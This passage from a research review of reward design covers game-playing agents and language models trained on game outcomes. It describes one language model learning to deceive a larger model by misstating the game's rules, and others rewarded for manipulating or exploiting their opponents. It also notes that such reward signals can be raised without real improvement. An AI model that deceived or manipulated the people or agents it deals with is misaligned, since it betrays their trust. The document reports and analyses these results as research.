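To correct this, Straka and Schmid added potential-based terms to the reward, which leave the best strategy unchanged. Their potential compared the two players' land, armies and castles, so the agent gained reward whenever its position improved relative to the opponent's. The new agent took fewer risks and built up an advantage before attacking. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the agent trained without shaping.

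Results against a common opponent suggest a smaller improvement. The unshaped agent won 68.8% of its games against the original imitation agent, and the shaped agent won 73.6%. These results put the shaped agent about 40 points ahead on the Elo rating scale, where a 100-point lead predicts winning about 64% of games. The shaped agent's 71.9% win rate in direct games against the unshaped agent corresponds to a lead of about 160 points. Much of that larger lead may therefore have come from a particular weakness in the unshaped agent, which would fit its description as aggressive and exploitable.

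The 71.9% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but this covers only luck in the games, not luck in training, because the figure compares one agent of each kind. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, an online account of both projects, Straka (2026) adds that he tried several sets of weights for land, armies and castles. Every shaped agent comfortably beat the unshaped one, but they played differently. One expanded harder, another hoarded its army and a third concentrated on castles. All these rewards have the same best strategies in theory, so the differences show how much a potential can affect the strategy a learner finds in limited training.

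Straka and Schmid then trained the agent against a pool of three earlier versions instead of only the latest one. The resulting agent won 70.2% of games against the shaped agent, so changing the training opponents made about as much difference in direct play as changing the reward had. But it won 73.6% of games against the imitation agent, the same as before. The final agent reached the top 25 players on the game's public ranking.

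### Superhuman play from wins and losses

The second project, described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), dropped the shaping. It trained an agent from random play with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other rewards. Over two months of rated games, one fixed version of the agent won 209 of 291 games against the two highest-rated human players. One of its two accounts was first in each of the ten weekly rankings that overlapped this period.

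The reward was only one of many differences between the projects:

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Win or loss, plus shaping | Win or loss only |
| Starting strategy | Imitation of strong human players | Random play |
| Training opponents | Three earlier versions | The current version of itself |
| Simulator speed | About 3,500 steps a second | Tens of millions of steps a second |
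| Amount of play | About 143 million steps | About 40 billion turns |
| Hardware | One graphics processor for 36 hours | Four newer processors for 7 days |
| Part of the network trained in self-play | Only the final layers | All of it |

The figure of 40 billion turns comes from multiplying the number of training rounds by the turns played in each. Straka's online account gives 260 billion steps. By either figure, the second agent had hundreds of times as much experience as the first.

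Straka says the first project needed shaping because it had too few games. A random player on a full-sized board almost never captures the enemy general, so a learner starting from scratch would have received almost no useful reward. Imitating people avoided this problem, and shaping provided more information from each game. A faster simulator made imitation and shaping less important. The second project also started the players close together and moved them apart as training progressed, which made early wins much more common.

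The team also did not discount later rewards. A discount factor below 1 can distort play even when the reward depends only on winning and losing. A losing agent can reduce its penalty by delaying defeat, so it has a reason to stall instead of gambling on a comeback, while a winning agent has a reason to take risks to finish sooner.

The second agent's success shows that shaping isn't necessary for superhuman play in Generals.io, but whether shaping would have helped is unknown, because no shaped agent had the same training.

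### Changing only the reward

Straka and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment with eight training runs, four for each reward. They paired each shaped run with a win-only run that had the same random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. All eight runs used the same network, learning algorithm, board size and schedule of starting distances. The two runs in each pair differed only in whether the reward included a potential-based term, this time for land and armies but not castles.

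Each run trained for 24 hours on one graphics processor and then continued for another 24. Saved versions from all the runs played each other, with 256 games per pair.

| Stage of training | Average lead of the shaped runs | Share of direct games won by the shaped runs |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,500 training rounds | Behind | not given |
| About 5,000 rounds (24 hours) | 149 Elo | 75% |
| About 10,000 rounds (48 hours) | 93 Elo | 65% |

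Between 2,500 and 6,000 rounds, the shaped agent led in all four pairs. By the end, two pairs were level (+2 and −1 Elo), while the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 Elo in the other two. With only four pairs and such varied results, the average effect at 48 hours is very uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about −80 to +270 Elo. The result at 24 hours is firmer because the results were consistent across all four pairs.

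The first version of the paper reached a different conclusion. In its experiment, which had three runs per reward, the shaped agents became unstable late in training while the win-only agents kept improving. Straka repeats this result in an online account and explains that shaping pulled the agent towards positions with more material even when they weren't the best way to win. The current version replaces that result with the eight-run experiment. There is therefore currently little evidence, at least in Generals.io, that shaping becomes harmful once games are plentiful.

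The new experiment shows that this form of shaping can speed up learning for a day or so, even with a fast simulator. Its runs were too small to show what would happen at full scale. The superhuman agent had about 15 times as much play as each of them, and it used a larger network, larger boards and a method that discarded less informative moves from training. In full-scale runs, the win-only agents might have caught up in all four pairs, or some shaped agents might have kept their lead. The games also measured strength only against agents from the same experiment, so a shaped agent could score higher and still be easier for a dedicated exploiter to beat.

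The 2025 agent's 143 million steps correspond to only about 540 rounds here. At that point the shaped agents were still behind on average, and they pulled ahead only after several times as much play. So the experiment also doesn't support the explanation that shaping helps when games are scarce and stops helping when they are plentiful. One possible reason for the delay is that the early rounds put the generals close together, where a quick attack matters more than land. The 2025 agent, however, already knew how to play when self-play began, so its shaping could address an established bad habit.

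### Gin rummy: style and strength

In gin rummy, each player holds ten cards and tries to arrange them into sets and runs. Cards that don't fit are called deadwood. A player can end a hand by knocking with at most ten points of deadwood, or by going gin with none, which earns a bonus. Waiting for gin gives the opponent time to knock first.

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, varied the reward for each kind of ending. The comparison is therefore about which results count as success, not whether reward arrives during play. They trained each agent against random players, its past versions and itself, then graded it against a fixed, hand-written expert that never appeared in training.

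Against a random player, the reward clearly affected style of play. When the reward favoured knocking, an agent knocked in 97% of games and won 99.4%. When it favoured gin, an agent went gin in 22% of games and won 98.3%. These win rates are weak evidence of strength, because even ordinary trained agents beat a random player almost every time.

Against the expert, the trained agents' gin rate fell below 1% under every reward tested. Rewarding gin three times as much as a knock produced about the same rate as giving no extra reward for gin. The expert went gin in only 0.7% to 1.7% of games, yet no trained agent won much more than a third of its games against it.

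Kelidari and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned that chasing gin loses to strong players. A simpler explanation is that the agents kept trying for gin, but the expert ended the hand before they could complete it. The expert knocks as soon as it can, whereas a random player gives its opponent much more time. The agents had never trained against the expert and had no memory of earlier turns, so they had little chance to learn a different style for it.

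Some evidence also suggests that reward affected strength as well as style. Kelidari and colleagues list rewarding knocks among the changes that improved results against the expert. Their strongest agent used such a reward and won 34.2% of 2,000 games against the expert, compared with about 30% for an earlier self-play champion. The strongest agent's training combined several changes, so the gain can't be credited to the reward alone.

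The reward comparison changed one setting at a time from a common baseline, but the paper doesn't report the number of training runs per setting. The broad comparisons used 400 to 600 games per setting, which leaves a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at these win rates, so a small difference in strength could easily go unnoticed.

Another reward in the study failed more clearly. It scored each move by how well it agreed with an evaluator's judgement over the next few steps. When the evaluator looked two steps ahead, the agent did not really learn. With five steps, the agent stopped improving after about 500,000 steps and collected immediate points instead of trying to win. A dense reward can create weak shortcuts like this when its extra terms aren't potential-based.

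The knock reward shows that a more forgiving reward can fit the aim of training better, as well as helping a weak learner. Gin scores higher, but knocking is usually the better way to win. If the aim is to win games, rewarding both knocks and gin fits that aim better than rewarding gin alone.

### Tennis: is defensive play caused by the reward?

In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) trained an agent in a simplified tennis simulation. The agent chooses a shot type, and the simulator randomly determines whether the shot wins the point, loses it or keeps the rally going. The opponent has no separate strategy, only a skill number that changes the odds of the agent's shots. Mohan raised this number in stages during training.

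The agent won all 50 evaluation matches against an opponent of skill 0.50, and 98% of matches against one of skill 0.55. But it played very defensively, relying on long rallies and few mistakes rather than attacking shots. Mohan attributes this to the penalty for losing a point and to the greater risk of attacking shots.

The reward is 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing it. An aggressive winning shot earns an extra 0.4, and an aggressive error gets −0.8 instead of −1. Each shot that keeps the rally going earns 0.05, and winning a rally of more than six shots earns another 0.4. Other bonuses apply to important points, whatever the shot.

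The published odds can be used to estimate the reward an agent would get by repeating one kind of shot until the point ended. The calculation starts after the serve and return, and ignores fatigue, the opponent's skill, discounting and the bonuses for important points.

| Shot | Wins, loses or continues | Share of points won | Average reward from the result alone | Average reward with the extra terms |
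|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive groundstroke | 16%, 15%, 69% | 51.6% | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Neutral rally shot | 9%, 7%, 84% | 56.3% | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Defensive lob | 6%, 5%, 89% | 54.5% | 0.09 | 0.60 |

The aggressive shot wins a point outright most often, but it loses one almost as often. The neutral shot eventually wins the largest share of points, and even the lob does better than attacking. Rewarding an agent only for points would therefore favor patient play in this simulator. The penalty for losing doesn't explain this by itself, since it is exactly as large as the reward for winning.

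The extra terms make lobs more attractive. About 0.40 of the lob's 0.60 comes from the small reward for continuing the rally, which outweighs the bonus for aggression. Without discounting, the reward would therefore push the agent from neutral shots towards lobs, and the agent would win slightly fewer points.

Discounting could reverse this preference, because an aggressive player finishes points sooner and starts earning reward from the next ones earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99 per shot, always attacking would be worth roughly twice as much over a long match as always lobbing. The reward therefore explains the defensive play only if the agent discounts later rewards lightly, whereas patient play has better odds in the simulator regardless of discounting.

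Mohan varied the network and the training schedule but not the reward, so the comparisons can't separate these causes. A useful test would be to train the same agent once without the reward for continuing and once with more realistic odds for attacking shots.

Small advantages on each point also add up. A player with an independent 55% chance of winning each point wins about nine in ten best-of-three matches. Once an agent is winning nearly every match, its win rate can't show whether a better style exists. Mohan's agent has done very well at winning in this simulator, but its strategy may be a poor basis for advice to tennis players because it depends on odds that real players don't face.

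### Coup and an earlier fighting-game benchmark

*CoupVisor* (2026) trained policies on logged games of Coup, a card game in which players bluff about which cards they hold. Which policy won depended on how reward was defined, so a ranking of learning methods under one definition may not hold under another.

Learning from logged games is also limited, whatever the reward, because the log contains results only for moves that somebody made. Suppose the players logged against the half-rock opponent chose rock and scissors but never paper. Rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25, so rock looks best, although paper would average +0.25. A learner that can play new games can discover this by trying paper, but one that has only the log must guess, and the guess may be badly wrong if the move is rare or the opponent would have responded differently.

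*FightLadder* (2024), a collection of fighting games for testing competitive agents, used a reward based on damage after win-only training failed. The new reward was denser and more forgiving, but it replaced the real aim with a stand-in. The same difficulty arose in the 2026 study of a two-player fighting game. Win-only training later succeeded in Generals.io, though, so the 2024 result is no reason to expect it to fail in complex games generally.

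### Why the results differ

More computing power makes a win-only reward easier to use, because a learner that plays billions of turns will see many wins even if they are rare at first. But shaping can still help. Straka and colleagues note that OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman play in the video game Dota 2 by self-play, relied on dense, hand-tuned shaping. Straka and colleagues' own shaped agents learned faster in the first day, even with the fast simulator.

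The longer a game is, the harder it is to tell from the final result which moves caused it. In Generals.io, credit for one win may have to be divided among a thousand moves, some of them bad. A gin rummy hand is much shorter, so rewards along the way help less and do more harm if they favour the wrong moves. A tennis match is long but each point is short, so a reward for every point already gives the agent frequent feedback on something close to the real aim.

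The two projects used different remedies partly because their agents started with different levels of skill and so had different problems. A random Generals.io player first has to win some games, and starting the players close together made that possible without shaping. The agent that had imitated people could already win games, but it got stuck in an aggressive style during self-play. Shaping helped by changing which improvements it found first.

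The opponents determine both what the agent learns and whether a difference between agents is visible. In the first Generals.io project, new agents trained against past versions that chose their moves at random, and they learned to exploit the resulting mistakes instead of playing more robustly. Straka and Schmid prevented this by making the past versions always choose their most likely move. Someone training an exploiter might have wanted to encourage this behavior, since an exploiter's purpose is to find its opponent's mistakes.

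A win-only reward is also easier to learn from in self-play than against a strong frozen opponent. Two equally strong copies each win about half of the games they finish, and a pass-or-fail reward gives the strongest signal when the success rate is near one half. An exploiter training against a strong frozen opponent may begin by losing every game. The superhuman Generals.io agent shows that rewarding only wins and losses can be enough when the opponent starts out equally weak, but a new exploiter facing that finished agent could go a very long time without a win.

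## Experiments with language models trained on game rewards

A language model has learned from a lot of text before it trains on a game. It often knows the rules and has some skill, so it can earn rewards that a learner starting from random play would almost never reach. It also starts with habits, such as favouring one move or accepting whatever the other player claims. Like the learner in the copying game that repeated its last move 90% of the time, a model with strong enough habits may never try a better strategy.

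A language model plays by writing text, and a program has to extract a legal move from it. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) traces one Connect Four loss to this step. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tried three times to play in a full column, so the program played the leftmost column for it, although a move in either of two other columns would have won immediately. If this happens during training, the model's reward depends on a move it did not choose.

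Attempts are also slow because each one can be a whole conversation, so researchers tend to use group-relative training with small groups. Many of these groups provide no training signal.

### Rewarding influence over the opponent

In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a frozen copy of itself. In their simplest game, the two models talk and then play one round of rock-paper-scissors. Before each message or move, a model writes reasoning that the other cannot see. A win earns 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0.

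To form a group, the training program copies an unfinished conversation eight times, and the learner writes a different reply in each copy. The program plays every copy to the end and uses the results to update the learner's probability of writing each reply. A run of 3,000 training steps took 1.5 to 3.5 days on one graphics processor.

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues also defined three signals of how well a conversation is going for the learner:

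- Internal state evaluation (ISE) measures how well the learner predicts the opponent. It is minus the KL divergence between the opponent's move probabilities and the ones the learner expects, so 0 is a perfect prediction and lower values are worse.
- State-relative performance (SRP) measures how well the learner acts on its own prediction. It takes the average payoff the learner would earn if the prediction were right, and places it on a scale from 0 for the worst available choice to 1 for the best.
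- Leverage opportunity (LO) is the most that any strategy could earn against the opponent's move probabilities. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors it ranges from 1, when the opponent mixes evenly, to 2, when the opponent is certain to play one particular move.

LO is the opponent's ceiling at that point in the conversation. Rewarding LO gives the learner credit for talking the opponent into a more exploitable position.

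If the probabilities are exact, the signals also give limits on the learner's average payoff. LO is the upper limit. The lower limit is the payoff the learner expects from its own prediction, minus C√(−ISE/2), where C is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The lower limit is too loose to help much here. For the untrained model, ISE was −0.77 and C was 2, so the limit was about 1.24 below the expected payoff, on a scale from 0 to 2.

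To test the signals as rewards, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues barred the learner from playing paper, without telling the opponent. They wanted to stop the learner from settling on a strategy that ignored the conversation. The last row of the table comes from a separate test with a much weaker KL penalty.

| Reward | Wins | Losses | Average payoff | ISE | LO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17% | 49% | 0.61 | −0.77 | 1.18 |
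| Final result only | 42% | 31% | 1.10 | −0.81 | 1.15 |
| Final result and ISE | 21% | 43% | 0.76 | −0.71 | 1.22 |
| Final result and LO | 56% | 16% | 1.40 | −0.85 | 1.50 |
| Final result, LO and natural dialogue | 57% | 17% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 1.55 |
| Final result only, KL penalty 100 times lighter | 58% | 27% | 1.30 | −3.53 | 1.12 |

Rewarding only the final result more than doubled the win rate but left LO almost unchanged. The model had apparently learned to play better against the opponent as it was, but not to influence it. Adding a reward for LO raised both LO and the win rate. The resulting messages were often unnaturally short, sometimes a single word, so the researchers added a small bonus for replies that another language model judged natural.

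Rewarding ISE made the learner's predictions slightly more accurate, but the learner won only half as many games as it did when rewarded for the final result alone. The researchers had planned to reward SRP too but dropped the idea after this result. There is therefore evidence that only one of the three signals helps.

A learner can raise any of these signals without playing better. It can predict the opponent accurately and then choose a bad move, or choose the best response to a move it wrongly predicted. LO doesn't depend on the learner's own move, so if the learner persuades the opponent to play paper and then plays rock, LO is 2 but the payoff is 0. Keeping the final result in the reward limits this problem, because the learner still gains by taking advantage of the opportunity it created.

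The comparison also understates how well the final result works as a reward. With a KL penalty one-hundredth as large, a model trained on the final result alone won 58% of its games. That model always played scissors, so its results show that the opponent played paper in 58% of games, rock in 27% and scissors in 15%. Scissors is the best single move against that mixture. The model trained on LO still averaged slightly more, 1.40 against 1.30, mainly because it lost less often.

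Conchello Vendrell and colleagues rejected the lighter penalty because they wanted a model that uses conversation strategically. For a designer who only wants to exploit this opponent, though, "always scissors" is a fairly good strategy. Other training settings mattered too. When the researchers trained a smaller set of added parameters on the final result, the win rate was 14%, lower than without training. They report no error bars for any of these comparisons.

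The scissors player's results also show that the LO measurements are inaccurate. It averaged 1.30 when LO was measured at 1.12, which is impossible if LO is a true maximum. The researchers estimate LO by asking the opponent for its move probabilities without the private reasoning it uses before a real move, and this reasoning can change its choice.

### Results in larger games

The main experiments added two games. In a price-setting game, two companies choose prices for five rounds, and the one with the lower price gets all the sales. In a bargaining game, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a price. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues compared GRPO with two other training methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour whichever of two replies led to a better result, while Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) trains it to imitate only the conversations with the best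 results.

| | Untrained | GRPO | DPO | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors: win rate | 31% | 73% | 71% | 51% |
| Rock-paper-scissors: LO | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.73 |
| Price-setting: share of the maximum profit | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Bargaining: power, where 0.5 is balanced | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

In rock-paper-scissors, now with all three moves allowed, STaR produced the highest LO but won far fewer games than the other methods. GRPO won the most games, although its LO was below the untrained model's. All the trained models used the reward that combined the final result, LO and natural dialogue. No model was trained on the final result alone, so these experiments can't show whether the LO and dialogue signals were necessary in the larger games.

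The frozen opponent was also very weak. In a published example of the bargaining game, the seller opened by offering boots for $30, below their production cost of $40, and then accepted $8.33. In the price-setting example, the DPO model exploited its opponent's weakness, but not fully. It talked about fair prices and then undercut its opponent by between $12 and $40 in every round. Undercutting by $1 each time would have been enough, and would have earned about a third more if the opponent had set the same prices.

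### Exploiting a larger model by misleading it

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduces Trust-and-Split, a game in which both players can gain, unlike rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each holds a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both propose how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to what they asked for. They see each other's hands and proposals before the next round.

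Two players who always give the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each. Two who always demand everything average 27.5.

The learner was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and its frozen opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The learner's reward was the value of its own coins in each round, with no pass mark. Averaged over three runs, it did poorly at first but began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. Sometimes it did this by misstating the rules. When it had scissors and its opponent had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get most of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, gave a similar result.

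The reward was informative partly because small changes in a proposal changed the payoff. If the opponent asks for five coins, the learner gets five by asking for five and about 6.7 by asking for ten. Attempts therefore earn different rewards long before the learner has a complete strategy.

Piche and colleagues also gave every game in a comparison group the same sequence of hands. Otherwise luck could hide the effect of the learner's choices, since a player who splits the coins equally gets 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one. When they removed this grouping from a related training method, its average payoff in the game fell from about 41 to 27, close to the model's payoff before training.

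With the same reward, the learner came to cooperate with a different frozen opponent, on average over eight runs. Piche and colleagues had trained this opponent with Advantage Alignment, a method that encourages an agent to help the other player when its own recent rounds have gone well and to stop helping when they have gone badly. The learner could not exploit this opponent, which behaved much like tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last choice.

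Results from pairing trained agents help explain the difference. Against the tit-for-tat-like agents, cooperative players averaged 37.1 points a round and greedy ones 30.0. An exploiter that learns to cooperate may therefore have found a good response to its opponent, even though it seems to have failed to exploit it. The opponents were not all equally reliable, though, since two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play.

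Greedy players earned 50.6 points a round against agents that always cooperated, barely more than the 49.9 that each cooperator earned when two played each other. But the cooperator's payoff fell to 17.5 against a greedy player. A designer who watched only the learner's reward could miss most of the harm to the opponent. Subtracting the opponent's payoff from that reward, as Guo and colleagues did in simulated sports and StarCraft II, would make the harm visible, but it would also reward the learner for harming the opponent even when the learner gains nothing.

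### Influencing an opponent that is still learning

If the opponent is also learning, a learner can gain by changing what the opponent learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used an algorithm called ShapeLLM to train a language model, which they call the shaper, to do this. Both players were copies of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and each move was a single token, the smallest unit of text the model writes.

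The players repeat a two-choice game for 20 rounds, which make up one episode, and the opponent updates its strategy after each episode. The shaper updates only after five episodes, and its reward is its total payoff across all of them. It can therefore gain from a move that loses points now but makes the opponent easier to exploit later. It also sees a running count of each combination of moves. The experiment changed how much of the play the shaper's reward covered, how often the shaper updated and what it could observe, but not how strict the reward was.

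Garcia Segura and colleagues tested four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.
- In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.
- In chicken, going straight pays against a player who swerves but is disastrous if both do it.
- In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a hare is safer for a player hunting alone.

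The table gives the average payoff per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaper had plenty to learn from because it received a numerical payoff every round and, with only two moves available, both players tried the useful combinations early. Garcia Segura and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares results with the learner's own estimate of future reward, so learning didn't depend on differences between results within a group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent began by cooperating often. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally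 cut it again.

The opponent's payoff of 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma is surprisingly low, because it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. One possible reason is that it had almost stopped trying defection and so had few examples in which defection gave a higher payoff. The shaper succeeded against opponents whose initial chance of cooperating was about 75%, 50% or 25%, but all of them were small models with the same learning method, and a better learner might avoid being exploited.

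Changing what the reward measured could produce cooperation instead. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper its highest payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the players almost always cooperated. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to the shaper cooperating and its opponent defecting.

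### Right-or-wrong and graded rewards in chess

Trust-and-Split and ShapeLLM both use payoffs with many levels. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a right-or-wrong reward with a graded one on chess puzzles. The model saw a position and a list of legal moves, reasoned in text and chose one move, without playing against a live opponent.

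The right-or-wrong reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The graded reward was the probability of winning after the chosen move, estimated by a chess network that solved 95.4% of puzzles. Hwang and colleagues call these rewards "sparse" and "dense", but both came after a single move, so the experiment varied the reward's strictness and detail, not its timing.

With the right-or-wrong reward, training failed completely for two of the three models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. The graded reward generally worked better because it usually gives different rewards to different wrong moves, so it can provide a signal even when every answer in a group is wrong. For example, a model choosing at random from 30 legal moves would find the solution about 3% of the time, so about 76% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one and give no signal under the right-or-wrong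 reward.

Even with the graded reward, every model levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5% for chess programs about as strong as a good club player. A forgiving pass mark probably did not cause this plateau, because the best move still earned the most. Before training, none of the models could correctly write out the position after a short sequence of moves, and Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models knew too little chess for any reward to compensate. First training two of the models on 1,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning did not raise the plateau.

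### Three levels of reward for a customer-service agent

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a task that isn't a game. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acted as a shop's customer-service agent and had to make the right changes to a database over several turns. The right-or-wrong reward was 1 only if the final database was correct. The graded reward measured how much of it was correct, and a third reward rounded that score to 0, 0.5 or 1. All three scored the finished attempt, but at different levels of detail.

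In each of five runs, Zhou and colleagues collected one set of attempts from the untrained model and used it for a single update with each reward. Differences between the updated models therefore could not come from having seen different attempts. On new tasks, the average partial-credit scores were:

- 0.522 for the untrained model
- 0.484 after the right-or-wrong update
- 0.560 after the three-level update
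- 0.563 after the fully graded update

The graded reward had an advantage of 0.079 over the right-or-wrong reward, and the three-level reward had an advantage of 0.076, or 96% as much. A designer may therefore need only one intermediate level to get most of the benefit, at least for the first update.

The right-or-wrong reward left the model worse than before training in four of the five runs. With so few runs, this decline is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the change is about −0.09 to +0.01. The partial-credit measure also resembles the graded reward, which gives that reward an advantage. But the model also fully solved more tasks after the graded update (40%) than before training (37%) or after the right-or-wrong update (about 35%).

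About 65% of groups contained different scores under the right-or-wrong reward, compared with 90% under the graded rewards. If the model had the same 37% chance of success on every task, only about 7% of groups of six would have identical scores, rather than the observed 35%. Its chances therefore probably varied widely between tasks.

Groups in which every attempt earned the same reward cannot make a model worse, so any harm must come from groups with mixed results. Each update used only eight tasks, so only about five groups had mixed results, and a lucky success in one of them could have reinforced bad play.

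Zhou and colleagues also varied which turns received credit. A successful attempt usually needs five to eight actions, such as looking up a customer and finding an order, but only the last one changes the database. Crediting only the turns with visible progress lowered the score by 0.053 relative to crediting every turn equally, and crediting random turns lowered it by about as much. More precise credit can therefore hurt when the reward does not measure the earlier steps.

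The model also needed some skill to benefit from any of these rewards. A 4-billion-parameter version completed the necessary steps in 24% of attempts, compared with about 70% for the larger model, and its results did not differ between rewards. The experiments also don't show what happens after many updates, when an agent might settle for half-correct work because it earns a reward of 0.5.

### Checking a judge before using its scores

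The quality of a graded reward depends on how well the grader judges moves. Designers who lack a strong chess network sometimes use a language model to score each move instead. Luan and colleagues tested language models in this role and compared training with and without their scores.

A Connect Four experiment compared 9,954 stored scores from a language model with tactical labels, which were worked out by going through the possible next moves. The scores had the correct sign 80% of the time, but 556 of 3,444 avoidable mistakes received positive scores. The training program found a stored score for fewer than half of the moves it looked up, so most moves earned no extra reward.

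Adding the judge's scores to the reward did not help a Qwen model that learned from its own games. Across three training runs, the model won 33 of 60 test games with the added scores and 39 of 60 when rewarded only for the final result. The difference is small for so few games, and there was no difference in one of the three runs.

A separate experiment replaced the judge with simple rules that rewarded good-looking moves. The original rules gave 0.6 for creating a threat and 0.3 for a necessary block. The learner won 57.2% of games when rewarded only for the final result, 46.7% when the rule-based reward was added, and 2.8% when the added reward's sign was reversed. The extra reward affected the learner but did not help it. Because the rules don't subtract the reward for a threat when the opponent blocks it, this reward isn't potential-based, and a learner might earn more reward by making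 threats that don't help it win.

Judging moves is harder in Goofspiel, where players secretly bid cards to win prize cards. Luan and colleagues gave the judge pairs of moves and checked whether it gave the higher score to the better move, as determined by values calculated for play against equilibrium opponents. They required 75% accuracy before using the scores for training. The first version got 7 of 29 pairs right and a revised version got 18, so neither passed. A judge for Leduc hold'em got 9 of 24.

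The reference values can be ambiguous because Goofspiel has more than one equilibrium, and which move is better can depend on which equilibrium the opponent plays. Of 90 pairs of moves that Luan and colleagues examined, 47 kept the same order against every equilibrium opponent they considered, 42 could become ties and one could reverse. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by calculating the values against the frozen opponent that the exploiter has to beat.

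### When all the attempts become alike

The rewards an agent receives can become less varied during training even if the designer never changes the reward rule. In *RAGEN* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained language models on small interactive tasks, including a slot-machine choice, box-pushing puzzles and a slippery grid. Some models improved at first but then began to repeat the same reasoning in nearly every attempt. The rewards within each group of attempts became almost identical, the updates became unstable and performance fell. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap". The spread of rewards often shrank before the average fell, so a designer can treat a shrinking spread as an early warning.

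An Echo Trap differs from the stall that a strict reward causes at the start of training. The learner has already had successes, but its attempts have become too similar to earn different rewards. Lowering the pass mark may not help, because nearly identical attempts tend to get nearly identical results under any pass mark.

Varied rewards can also hide the fact that a model has stopped varying its moves. The model that Conchello Vendrell and colleagues trained with a light KL penalty always played scissors, but it still won, lost and drew because the opponent's moves varied. The differences in reward came only from the opponent's moves, so the model could not learn from them when to play rock. A designer would have to track the model's moves as well as its rewards to notice the problem.

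Too much variety can also be a problem. When Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, using settings chosen for Qwen, the model's choices became much more random after about 400 steps. By the end of all three runs, it was writing malformed text.

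## What large training runs show about agents built to find weaknesses

OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, came from a single training run that lasted ten months. Its developers changed the network, the training process or the game version more than twenty times during the run. Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that experiments on this scale cost too much to check every choice, so they settled many details, including some large ones, without a full test. The big StarCraft II projects have the same limitation. A successful run shows that a combination of methods can work, but not which of them were necessary. Some teams also ran smaller comparisons lasting days, which are better evidence about the individual methods but not about how those methods behave over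 weeks of training.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player commands one of three races with different units. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the league behind it, in which twelve agents trained together for 44 days. Each race had four:

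- One main agent, which should end up able to beat everybody. It plays 35% of its games against the current main agents, 50% against saved versions of every player in the league, and 15% against past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat.
- One main exploiter, which plays only against main agents.
- Two league exploiters, which play against saved versions from the whole league and look for weaknesses that all of them share.

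All three kinds of agent receive the same reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. An exploiter looks for weaknesses because of the opponents it plays. DeepMind's 2019 post *AlphaStar* compares exploiters to training partners who expose a friend's flaws instead of trying to beat every opponent.

A game takes thousands of actions, so a beginner would learn almost nothing from a reward given only at the end. AlphaStar's agents therefore start from a network trained to imitate human games, which by itself outranked 84% of players. Main agents never return to this network, but main exploiters restart from it each time they finish training. As the main agents improve, each new main exploiter starts further behind and wins less often.

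### Choosing opponents by win rate

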